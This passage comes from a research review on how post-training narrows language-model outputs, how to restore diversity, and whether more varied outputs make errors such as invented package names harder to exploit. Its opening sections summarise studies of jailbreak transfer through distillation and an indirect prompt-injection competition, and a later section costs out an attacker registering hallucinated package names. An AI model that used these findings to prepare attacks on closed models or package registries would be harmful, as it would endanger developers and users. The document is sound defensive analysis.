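Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether distillation can help an attacker. They trained three open "student" models on harmless answers from a "teacher" model in another family, adding examples of each student's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. In all three cases, attacks that worked on the student then worked better on the teacher, although the student had never seen the teacher respond to a harmful request. An attacker could therefore use a distilled copy to prepare attacks on a model whose internals are secret.

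Angell and colleagues attribute this to similarity in how the models represent text internally. They measured how often two models placed the same harmless prompts close together, on a scale from 0 to 1. Distillation raised the score by 0.10 to 0.14, but barely changed it when teacher and student came from the same family. Among 20 open models, no highly similar pair had weak transfer of attacks.

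These results concern a student and its teacher, whereas a shared weakness across the industry would require two students of the same teacher to be vulnerable to the same attack. Angell and colleagues also compared the trained student with the same student before training, not with a copy trained on another model's answers. They counted only attacks that were strong against the student. If training made the student harder to attack, fewer attacks would have qualified, and those would have been stronger ones, which may transfer well whatever the student has learned.

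An attack's strength can make a large difference to whether it works on other models. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to misdirect 13 models with instructions hidden in material the models read. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

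One set of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models, so models from different companies do share some weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues did not examine whether shared teachers caused them. The transfer rates may also be higher than they would be under ordinary conditions. The rerun included only 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, and participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another.

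Some flaws seem less likely to spread. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers gave teacher models a hidden trigger that almost always made them refuse. Students trained on the teachers' text picked up little of this behaviour, but could pick up much more from the teachers' full output probabilities. Broader traits, such as a teacher's performance on a particular benchmark, passed to students even through text that looked unrelated. A model trained on a rival company's published answers may therefore pick up general habits more readily than rare, specific flaws.

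Distillation is common in 2026, but distilled models don't necessarily share a teacher. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, described in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' outputs. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that the smaller Qwen 3 models learned from larger models in their own family, while Gemma 3 had an external teacher that its developer has not named.

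### Can defenders fix a shared flaw once for everyone?

When thousands of organisations run the same product, one patch can protect them all. Schneier gives quick patching as one reason worms don't infect every vulnerable computer. Similarly, if a registry blocks an invented package name, it protects the users of every model that suggests that name.

A shared weakness also makes each successful attack more useful, because other companies can use it to test their own models. The competition's results suggest that attacks on the most robust models are the most informative. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave the full set to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

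Similar training can give the same flaw to models maintained by different developers. If a teacher model's developer corrects a weakness, student models that have already learned from the teacher don't change. Each student's developer has to find out about the problem and retrain or protect its own model, and people may keep using old copies they have downloaded. An attacker might therefore need to discover the flaw only once to exploit it in many models.

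Angell and colleagues recommend relying more on separate filters that check a model's inputs or outputs. Developers can update a filter without retraining the model, and if several companies used the same filter, one update could protect all their products. But attackers would then have a shared target in that filter. The Air Force workshop raised the same concern about software that runs many servers on one machine, because an attacker who takes control of that software can reach every server it hosts.

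## Which methods restore diversity, and what do they cost in helpfulness?

Users can get more varied answers from a model by changing its sampling settings or the prompt, and developers can change the training so that answers vary more by default. Both work to some extent, but most of the evidence comes from creative writing, where another model usually judges quality, and little of it concerns factual accuracy or safety.

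### Why a higher temperature soon produces nonsense

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, but it makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step, and the risk of picking a nonsensical one adds up over an answer. Suppose that at each step one sensible token has 99.99% of the probability and 100,000 nonsensical ones share the other 0.01% equally. At temperature 1, about 0.5% of 50-token answers contain some nonsense. At temperature 1.4, the nonsensical tokens' combined probability rises to 3.6% per step, and 84% of answers contain some.

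Slocum and colleagues asked a Mistral model tuned with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. At temperature 1, it kept calling the doctor Amelia. At 1.4, the details varied more, but one story broke down into stray words and fragments of computer code. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also reports that raising the temperature of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to get more varied descriptions of fictional people sharply reduced quality.

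Some sampling methods are meant to avoid this by discarding the least likely tokens. One of them, min-p, discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. When Jiang and colleagues tried it in their study of similar answers across models, 81% of answer pairs still had an embedding similarity above 0.7. They concluded that developers need to solve the problem in training.

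Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence against other remedies. They also doubt that min-p increases diversity, because the human ratings its developers collected show no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity.

### Asking for variety

Changing the prompt works better. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics, and compared a plain request with five rewordings fixed in advance. The rewordings included asking for a "creative" metaphor, telling the model to consider what most models would write and then do something different, and telling it to answer as a poet known for startling images.

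All five rewordings increased the effective rank of the answers, a measure of how many independent directions their embeddings spread across. The poet prompt raised it most, from 17.4 to 28.9 within one model's answers and from 43.7 to 120.2 across all the models together. It also produced the shortest answers, so the gain can't be due to extra length.

The evidence that the answers contained more ideas is weaker. A language model sorted them by their central idea, and under the strongest rewordings the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. The sorting model also failed to classify 39% to 45% of these answers, compared with 20% for the plain request. Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure whether the metaphors got better or worse.

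Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues developed, asks for several answers at once and a probability for each. With the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee", it works like this:

1. An added instruction tells the model to write five responses, each with a numerical probability.
2. The model writes the list. In the published example, a joke about a latte in therapy gets 0.15, an espresso pun 0.12, an error-message joke and a cold-brew joke 0.07 each, and a joke about anger management 0.06.
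3. A person or program picks one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. The five add up to 0.47, so a proportional draw would choose the latte joke 32% of the time.

The familiar mugging pun, which the model gave all five times when asked directly, isn't on the list. The model writes the probabilities as text rather than reading them from its internal scores, so they may not match how often it would tell each joke.

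Zhang and colleagues explain the method by arguing that different requests have different typical replies. The most typical reply to a request for a joke is one very common joke, whereas the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes is a varied list. They tested it on three kinds of creative writing. In the table, diversity is the embedding-based score as a percentage, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality. All figures are averages over several models:

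| Prompt | Poems: diversity | Poems: quality | Stories: diversity | Stories: quality | Jokes: diversity | Jokes: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 61.9 | 22.2 | 59.3 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 61.2 | 29.6 | 56.9 | 58.8 | 82.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 61.0 | 34.7 | 56.5 | 62.5 | 82.8 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 64.7 | 38.2 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 83.0 |

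Most of the improvement comes from asking for a list. Asking for a list without probabilities achieves 59% of the basic method's gain on stories, 66% on poems and 89% on jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. It asked models for up to 50 answers to simple questions and measured how many of the possible answers they covered. Adding probabilities to its own list prompt lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 90% to 84% and raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 89% to 90%.

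The average loss of quality is small, but the effect varies widely between models. GPT-4.1 mini's story score fell from 50.1 to 43.4 with the basic method, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's poems improved from 60.6 to 69.7. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle with the more complicated request. They also asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were, though not how good they were. The raters found that the method made answers more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the score for pairs of jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01.

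Verbalized Sampling also reduced accuracy in one test. Zhang and colleagues put 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state", to eight models and drew 100 answers per question. Asked directly, the models produced only 10% of the possible correct answers. Verbalized Sampling raised this to 67%, and asking for a plain list raised it to 64%. But with both methods, the share of responses that were correct fell from almost 100% to 96%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as no loss of quality, but one response in 25 was now wrong. They also report no loss from Verbalized Sampling in separate tests of commonsense reasoning and safety.

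Someone who needs only one answer also has to pay for the four that go unused.

### Can prompting recover what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes at inference, when people use the finished model, cannot by themselves recover the diversity that post-training removes. They turned off a finished model's step-by-step reasoning but did not test prompts that ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose results seem to contradict this claim, tested such prompts and found that they increase diversity. However, they compared the results with the same models' answers to a plain request, so their experiment does not show that prompting restores the diversity lost in training.

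Zhang and colleagues come closer to testing whether diversity can be recovered. They had successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model continue poems. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the model scored 10.8% with direct requests (24% of the base model's score) and about 30% with Verbalized Sampling (two-thirds of it). Prompting may therefore recover much of the variety that seems to have been lost.

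A model writing a list can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, which the base model couldn't do when it wrote each poem separately. The list's variety may therefore come from avoiding repeats rather than from the base model's original range, so the two-thirds figure doesn't measure how much of that range the method recovered.

A model's default behavior matters as much as what a careful prompt can achieve, because most people ask for one answer in plain words and will keep getting the usual one. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the company running a model could fix this by adding a request for variety to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts.

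### Training a model to stay varied

Slocum and colleagues' Soft Preference Learning changes the penalty in preference tuning that causes much of the narrowing. The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities. Cross-entropy measures how unlikely the reference model finds the tuned model's answers, and entropy measures how widely the tuned model spreads its own probability. Ordinary RLHF gives both the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning gives the entropy its own weight, α, and maximises

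average reward + α × entropy − β × cross-entropy

The best possible model then gives answer y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

When α equals β, this is the usual formula. A larger α weakens the effect of small differences in reward. In the earlier example of a 60:40 preference with β at 0.1, the preferred answer's share falls from 98% to 88% at α = 0.2 and to 60% at α = 1, which matches the share of raters who preferred it.

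A large α also weakens the influence of the reference model, which keeps the text sensible. If two answers earn the same reward but the reference model gives one a million times less often than the other, a model tuned with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives it only about four times less often. Slocum and colleagues found that quality began to fall at high values of α and that moderate values worked best. They suggest rater error as another reason, since a model that reproduces every disagreement among raters also reproduces their mistakes. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one of the study's datasets, and much of that disagreement was probably random error.

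The ratio α/β acts as a temperature for whole answers instead of single tokens. On a dataset of chat requests, Slocum and colleagues compared adjusting this ratio with adjusting ordinary temperature, using three measures of quality and three of diversity. Adjusting the ratio gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity on all nine pairs of measures, and on six of them when compared with a wider set of sampling methods, including min-p. Even at very high settings, it rarely produced nonsense.

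That last advantage may arise because training compares only readable answers from the preference data, so nothing in training pushes the model towards nonsense. The formula alone doesn't explain the advantage. If each token's probabilities didn't depend on the earlier tokens, the two kinds of temperature would give identical results.

Lanchantin and colleagues leave the training formula alone and change the examples. Their method, Diverse Preference Optimization, builds each training pair as follows:

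1. The model writes many answers to one prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Answers near the top of the range of scores form one group, and answers near the bottom form another.
3. The preferred example is the most unusual answer in the top group. The rejected example is the most common one in the bottom group.
4. Ordinary DPO trains the model on the pair.

Standard DPO uses the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. If the mugging pun scored slightly higher than an equally acceptable joke about cold brew, standard DPO would reinforce the pun, while the new method would reinforce the joke that the model tells less often. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare among the other answers, or because another model picks it out as different. A setting called ρ controls how wide the high- and low-scoring groups are, and at 0% the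 method is the same as standard DPO.

In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent people with a first name, a city of birth and a job, in a fixed format. The researchers drew 10,000 answers from each model. Distinct values are the number of different names, cities or jobs divided by the number of valid answers, averaged over the three:

| Model | Distinct values | Quality score | Valid format |
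|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 0.140 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before training | 24.1% | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| After DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 | 99.99% |
| After Diverse Preference Optimization | 54.1% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

The paper's summary reports a 45.6% gain over DPO, but that figure is a difference in percentage points. The new model gave more than six times as many distinct values as the DPO model. The test was easy, though, because training used the same single prompt as the evaluation and rewarded rare names, cities and jobs, which is almost exactly what the evaluation counted.

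In the second test, the model had to list five words for a story with a given title, using 1,000 titles that were not in the training set. At ρ = 30%, its lists were 74.6% more varied than those of a DPO model, and their quality score was 6.4% lower. The diversity gain shrank when the original Llama model turned the lists into one-paragraph stories. These stories contained 15% more distinct words than those based on the DPO model's lists, and their quality score was about 2% lower. The researchers did not test factual accuracy or safety.

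Sinha and colleagues designed inverse probability scaling to cancel the extra reinforcement that common answers receive. They divide each answer's reward by its share of the current batch. Suppose that in 16 attempts at a question, a model gives one right answer 12 times and another four times. Ordinary training gives the first answer three times as much total reward. With scaling, each copy of the first answer receives 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each copy of the second receives 1/0.25, or 4, so both answers total 16. A cap limits the reward for very rare answers.

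They tested it on three kinds of puzzle with many valid solutions and measured what share of those solutions the trained model found. The share rose from 16% to 44% for working out causes from experimental data, from 32% to 90% for reconstructing three-dimensional shapes, and from 9.5% to 61% for finding logical rules that fit genetic data.

The first of these gains depends heavily on batch size and cap. Of the 15 combinations tried, 44% was the best result and the worst was under 18%, barely better than ordinary training.

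The method aims to make each answer's probability proportional to its reward, so it also needs a reward that gives wrong answers almost nothing. If the right answer earns 1 and ten wrong ones earn 0.2 each, the right answer's target probability is only a third. Sinha and colleagues warn that greater diversity can preserve bad answers if the reward doesn't penalise them enough. The method therefore suits RLVR better than preference tuning, where a reward model usually gives flawed answers partial credit. It also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same, which is easy for a puzzle but hard for an essay. The experiments did not include ordinary chat.

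### Different words, same kind of story

More varied wording does not guarantee more varied content. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines how a story's emotional tone develops and what kind of opening it has, two features that common diversity measures can miss. Both became more uniform even in models whose training was intended to preserve diversity. A preliminary analysis attributes this to hidden preferences in the reward, which training exploits and amplifies.

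A serious problem for methods that choose examples by rare words or low probability is that they can miss similarities in plot. A story can have an unusual setting and vocabulary but still open with the same kind of scene as all the others and move from loss to hope as they do. If the reward model scores that pattern slightly higher, most high-scoring answers will have it, and choosing the most unusual of them may not remove it.

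Conversely, stories can be similar in general content but differ in their specific claims. The finished Olmo 3 models' stories were much more alike by embeddings, but they still scored as logically distinct on the classifier that Karouzos and colleagues used (1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct, where 1 means unrelated). A developer therefore has to decide which kind of variety matters before choosing a method or claiming that it works.

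### When there is only one right answer

A request for a story has many good answers, so variety can be useful in itself. When a question has one right answer, spreading probability over more answers usually makes a single attempt less accurate, but it can help if the model's most likely answer is wrong and the model is sampled many times.

Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability on one answer and splits the rest evenly among nine others. Applying a temperature of 1.5 to whole answers lowers the most likely answer to 68% and raises each of the others from 1.1% to 3.6%. Accuracy on one attempt falls by 22 points if the most likely answer is right, but if one of the others is right, the chance of finding it at least once in 128 attempts rises from 76% to 99%.

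Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with standard DPO and with Soft Preference Learning, then gave each version up to 128 attempts at each maths problem. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning with 128 attempts beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. It needed only 84 attempts to match standard DPO with 128. The more varied models did worse with only one attempt. Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right, for instance by running a program's tests.

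Training for more entropy doesn't always reduce accuracy, however. On the multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA and MMLU, models trained with α slightly above β were more accurate and better calibrated than the DPO model. A small correction for overconfidence can therefore help even when a question has only one right answer.

Varied methods can be valuable even in maths, where a problem may have one solution but several ways to reach it. Training questions for another model should also cover different kinds of problem. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 maths questions each and used them to train three small models. Before this training, the small models averaged 32.8% on maths tests. Their average fell to 30.6% after training on questions written one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with questions from plain lists and 36.1% with questions from Verbalized Sampling.

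Post-training removes useful variety as well as useless variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that diversity fell more on easy tasks with one dominant solution method than on harder ones. But the Think model also lost 78% of the base model's diversity on prompts about contested values, where a good answer includes a range of views. A single setting for every request would therefore allow too little variety on some tasks and too much on others.

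An advantage of prompts is that people can ask for variety only when they want it. Verbalized Sampling also lets them choose how much. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, asking for answers with lower stated probabilities produced more varied poems, stories and jokes. *PRISM* (2026) aims to train models to produce variety on demand, and reports that this training kept answers varied during later reinforcement learning on maths and code.

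## Would more varied outputs make errors harder to exploit?

More varied outputs protect users from an attacker who can prepare for only one or two of a model's mistakes. They help much less against one who can prepare for hundreds, and they do harm if the variety brings enough extra mistakes.

### How many mistakes can the attacker prepare for?

The earlier formula, e × s, assumed one prepared answer. If the attacker prepares for k wrong answers, the chance of success on each request is

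e × Sₖ

where e is the error rate and Sₖ is the share of errors that fall on the k most common wrong answers. S₁ is the same as s. Sₖ reaches 100% once the attacker has prepared for every mistake the model makes.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. A concentrated model is wrong 4% of the time, with 30% of its errors on one answer and the rest split evenly among 70 others. A varied model is wrong 6% of the time, with 5% of its errors on one answer and the rest split evenly among 190 others. The attacker's chance of success is:

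| Answers prepared (k) | Concentrated model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 191 or more | 4.0% | 6.0% |

An attacker who prepares for one wrong answer succeeds a quarter as often against the varied model as against the less varied one. This advantage shrinks as the attacker prepares for more answers, and from about 125 onwards the varied model is the easier target. An attacker who can prepare for every wrong answer succeeds whenever the model is wrong, so only the error rate matters.

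Whether variety helps therefore depends on how many answers an attacker can prepare. A website that locks an account after five wrong passwords limits k to five. Registering a package is free, so the main expense is finding the names. Churilov puts the cost of about 200,000 queries across five models at roughly $1,160, or 0.6 cents per answer. At that price, finding all 191 of the varied model's mistakes on one prompt would take about 19,000 answers and cost about $110. The cost rises if each new wording of a request produces different mistakes.

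The Air Force workshop recommended small differences between copies of a program, which give protection because an attack has to match the copy a particular victim is running. Variety in the package names that models invent gives less protection, because a registry can hold hundreds of malicious packages at once and an attack succeeds if a programmer installs any one of them.

The package names that real models invent fall somewhere between those of the two imaginary models. The 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented made up 42% of the invented mentions, so S₁₀₄ was at least 42% for the five models combined. Covering the other 58% would take 2,178 more names. Even those wouldn't cover every future mistake, because most of them appeared only once or twice and new requests would produce new names. Variety could therefore still matter to an attacker with a hundred names, but it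 would matter less to one with thousands.

Concentration also helps defenders, because blocking the k most common invented names removes a share Sₖ of the errors. In the example, blocking ten names would remove 39% of the concentrated model's errors but less than 10% of the varied model's.

### What more randomness does to errors

The example assumes that the varied model makes more mistakes than the concentrated one. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* seems to support this assumption. The eight small models in the paper invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named under ordinary sampling, compared with 19.3% under greedy decoding.

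The two conditions are not closely comparable. The models named 79,965 packages under ordinary sampling and only 47,796 under greedy decoding, and the overall rates give more weight to models that name more packages. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters supplied 42% of the names invented under ordinary sampling, and its own rate fell from 35.1% to 14.9% under greedy decoding. Among the other seven models, the average rate barely changed, from 20.4% to 20.0%. Greedy decoding lowered the rate for three of the eight models and raised it for three. The other two had identical rates under both settings in all four programming languages tested, which is suspicious if the settings really differed.

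The study also didn't measure how concentrated the invented names were, and greedy decoding makes them as concentrated as possible for any one prompt. Suppose each answer names one package and users repeat a prompt exactly. Under greedy decoding, an attacker could predict every invented name, so the chance of success would equal the error rate of 19.3%. Ordinary sampling would be safer, despite its higher error rate, if the most common invented name for each prompt made up less than 78% of the invented names. However, wider sampling can also produce unsafe answers that a model would otherwise rarely give.

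Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, came closer to measuring the benefit of variety. They had 14 models write programs for three programming-contest problems and ran the programs on up to 5,000 test cases. They calculated how much reliability would improve if two programs ran together in a system that fails only when both fail on the same case. If each program fails on 10% of cases and both fail on 2%, the improvement factor is 5.

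For pairs of model-written programs, the factor rose with temperature on two of the problems, reaching 3.5 and 4.7 at temperature 1.5, but stayed at about 1.15 on the third. On the problem with the largest gain, however, the number of programs that passed at least one test fell by almost half, from 3,723 at temperature 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5.

This suggests that randomness can make programs fail on different inputs, which would make it harder to break two of them with the same input. But the factor can also rise because the programs fail less often. Higher temperatures may have removed the weakest models' programs from the comparison, since the researchers discarded any program that failed every test. Two programs can fail on the same input in different ways. The programs were also contest solutions, which had nothing to attack.

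Almeida and colleagues got variety another way, by asking for programs in different languages. For one problem, among programs that failed on average in one case in 20,000, pairing C++ with Java gave a factor of about 44,000, compared with 4,800 for pairs drawn from all the models' programs. They warn that figures for such reliable programs can depend on a single remaining fault. Still, the result suggests that changing the task can make errors more varied without making token choices more random.

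### Removing the mistake instead

A lower error rate protects users no matter how many answers an attacker prepares. For package names, the most direct remedy is to stop the model from writing names that don't exist. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with software that follows the model's output as it is generated. When the model starts to write a package name in a Python install command, the software sets the probability of any token that can't lead to a name on a stored list of 706,618 real packages to zero. It doesn't restrict the rest of the answer.

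Five models invented between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages they recommended without this restriction and none with it, which the design guarantees for the commands it covers. Answers took 7% to 28% longer to generate with the restriction. Scores on HumanEval didn't change, but that test asks for short functions that seldom need an install command, so the restriction would rarely have applied. The software doesn't cover other places where programs list the packages they need, and a real package isn't necessarily the right one for the task.

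A more serious weakness is that a registry check can approve malware, because it accepts any invented name that an attacker has already registered. Churilov describes a related problem, called oracle poisoning, in methods that use a registry to teach a model which names to avoid. If an attacker registers an invented name first, the training treats it as valid. In Churilov's data such registrations were rare, but at least one carried malware.

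An old copy of the registry would exclude names that attackers registered later, but it would also exclude new legitimate packages. Updating the copy, as Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend, lets in both. A possible compromise is to accept only packages that existed before the model's training data ended. This would exclude packages that attackers registered after sampling made-up names from the finished model. It would still allow older malware and trusted packages that attackers had taken over.

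Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing*, used that date rule to decide which package names counted as real. Their remedy is to find the five parts of the network that most affect how likely it is to produce invented names rather than real ones, then train small additions to those parts. The training makes real names more likely and invented names less likely, and penalises other changes in behaviour.

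Researchers edited three models, using 50 prompts at a time, and tested them on other prompts that had often led to invented package names. The share of invented packages fell from 44% to 15% when the models recommended packages, from 33% to 22% when they wrote install commands, and only from 26% to 23% when they wrote whole programs. Many errors therefore remained in the tasks where they matter most. Each edit took under two minutes, and HumanEval scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.6 percentage points.

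A model with a low error rate can also be useless. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues gave a Llama model ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples, it stopped inventing packages in install commands because it stopped naming packages at all.

More varied passwords are harder to guess, but the variety has to come from a secure random-number generator, which makes every possible password equally likely and takes almost no compute to run. Irregular, quoted in TechRadar's *Don't trust AI to come up with a strong new password*, considers the weakness of model-written passwords "unfixable by prompting or temperature adjustments". Sixteen bytes from an operating system's generator provide 128 bits of randomness, well above the 80-bit minimum that *Qatsi* (2025) recommends for a master secret. A billion guesses would have about three chances in 10³⁰ of finding such a password.

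Code can't be checked for security flaws against a list of valid answers, so developers have to look for the flaws. *WildCode Revisited* compared several ways of prompting models to write safer code, and adding a scanner's findings to the prompt reduced the severity of flaws most consistently. This method requires extra checking and produces false alarms, which made up roughly a fifth of the findings that Kordonsky and colleagues checked by hand. Scanners also miss flaws that their rules don't cover. If many companies used the same scanner, their remaining flaws would tend to be of the same kinds.

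Reducing flaws doesn't have to make code much more uniform. *SecureForge* (2026) reports that automatically improving models' prompts lowered the rate of vulnerabilities in their code, while the overlap in wording between programs rose only slightly. The overlap measure doesn't show whether the remaining flaws became easier to predict.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have tried restoring a model's output diversity and then measured whether its errors became harder to exploit. Kordonsky and colleagues suggest that future work test whether training for diversity would make hidden flaws in web applications less predictable.

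Invented package names would be the easiest errors to test first. Researchers could take one model after supervised fine-tuning and train several copies, one with standard DPO and the others with methods designed to preserve variety. They would give every copy the same few thousand coding requests. For each copy, they would list the k most common invented names in half of the answers, as an attacker would, and count how often those names appeared in the other half. Using the same answers for both steps would exaggerate the attacker's success, because a name that appeared only once would count as a correct prediction.

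The requests should come in several wordings, because a list that works for only one exact wording would be of little use to an attacker. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) found, across three models and five programming languages, that changing a single character in a prompt could turn secure code into vulnerable code. The researchers would also need to count the useful packages each copy named, because a model that named none would otherwise look safe.

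Researchers already collect most of the necessary data, but they usually publish error rates without the frequency of each error. Liu, Liu and colleagues come closer by counting distinct invented package names. In one of their comparisons, giving a DeepSeek model a list of relevant real packages before it answered cut its mentions of invented packages from 155 to 132 but raised the number of distinct invented names from 74 to 87. For Llama 3.1, the same remedy lowered both numbers, from 113 mentions to 109 and from 88 names to 75. A remedy can therefore make errors rarer while making the remaining errors either more or less varied, so the error rate alone isn't enough to tell whether variety rose or fell.

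It would be most useful to know how many package names (k) an attacker must register before a more varied model stops being safer. Variety would offer little protection against someone who can register packages for free if that number were 20. If it were 20,000, attackers would have to sample far more answers and publish far more packages, so registries would be more likely to notice them.
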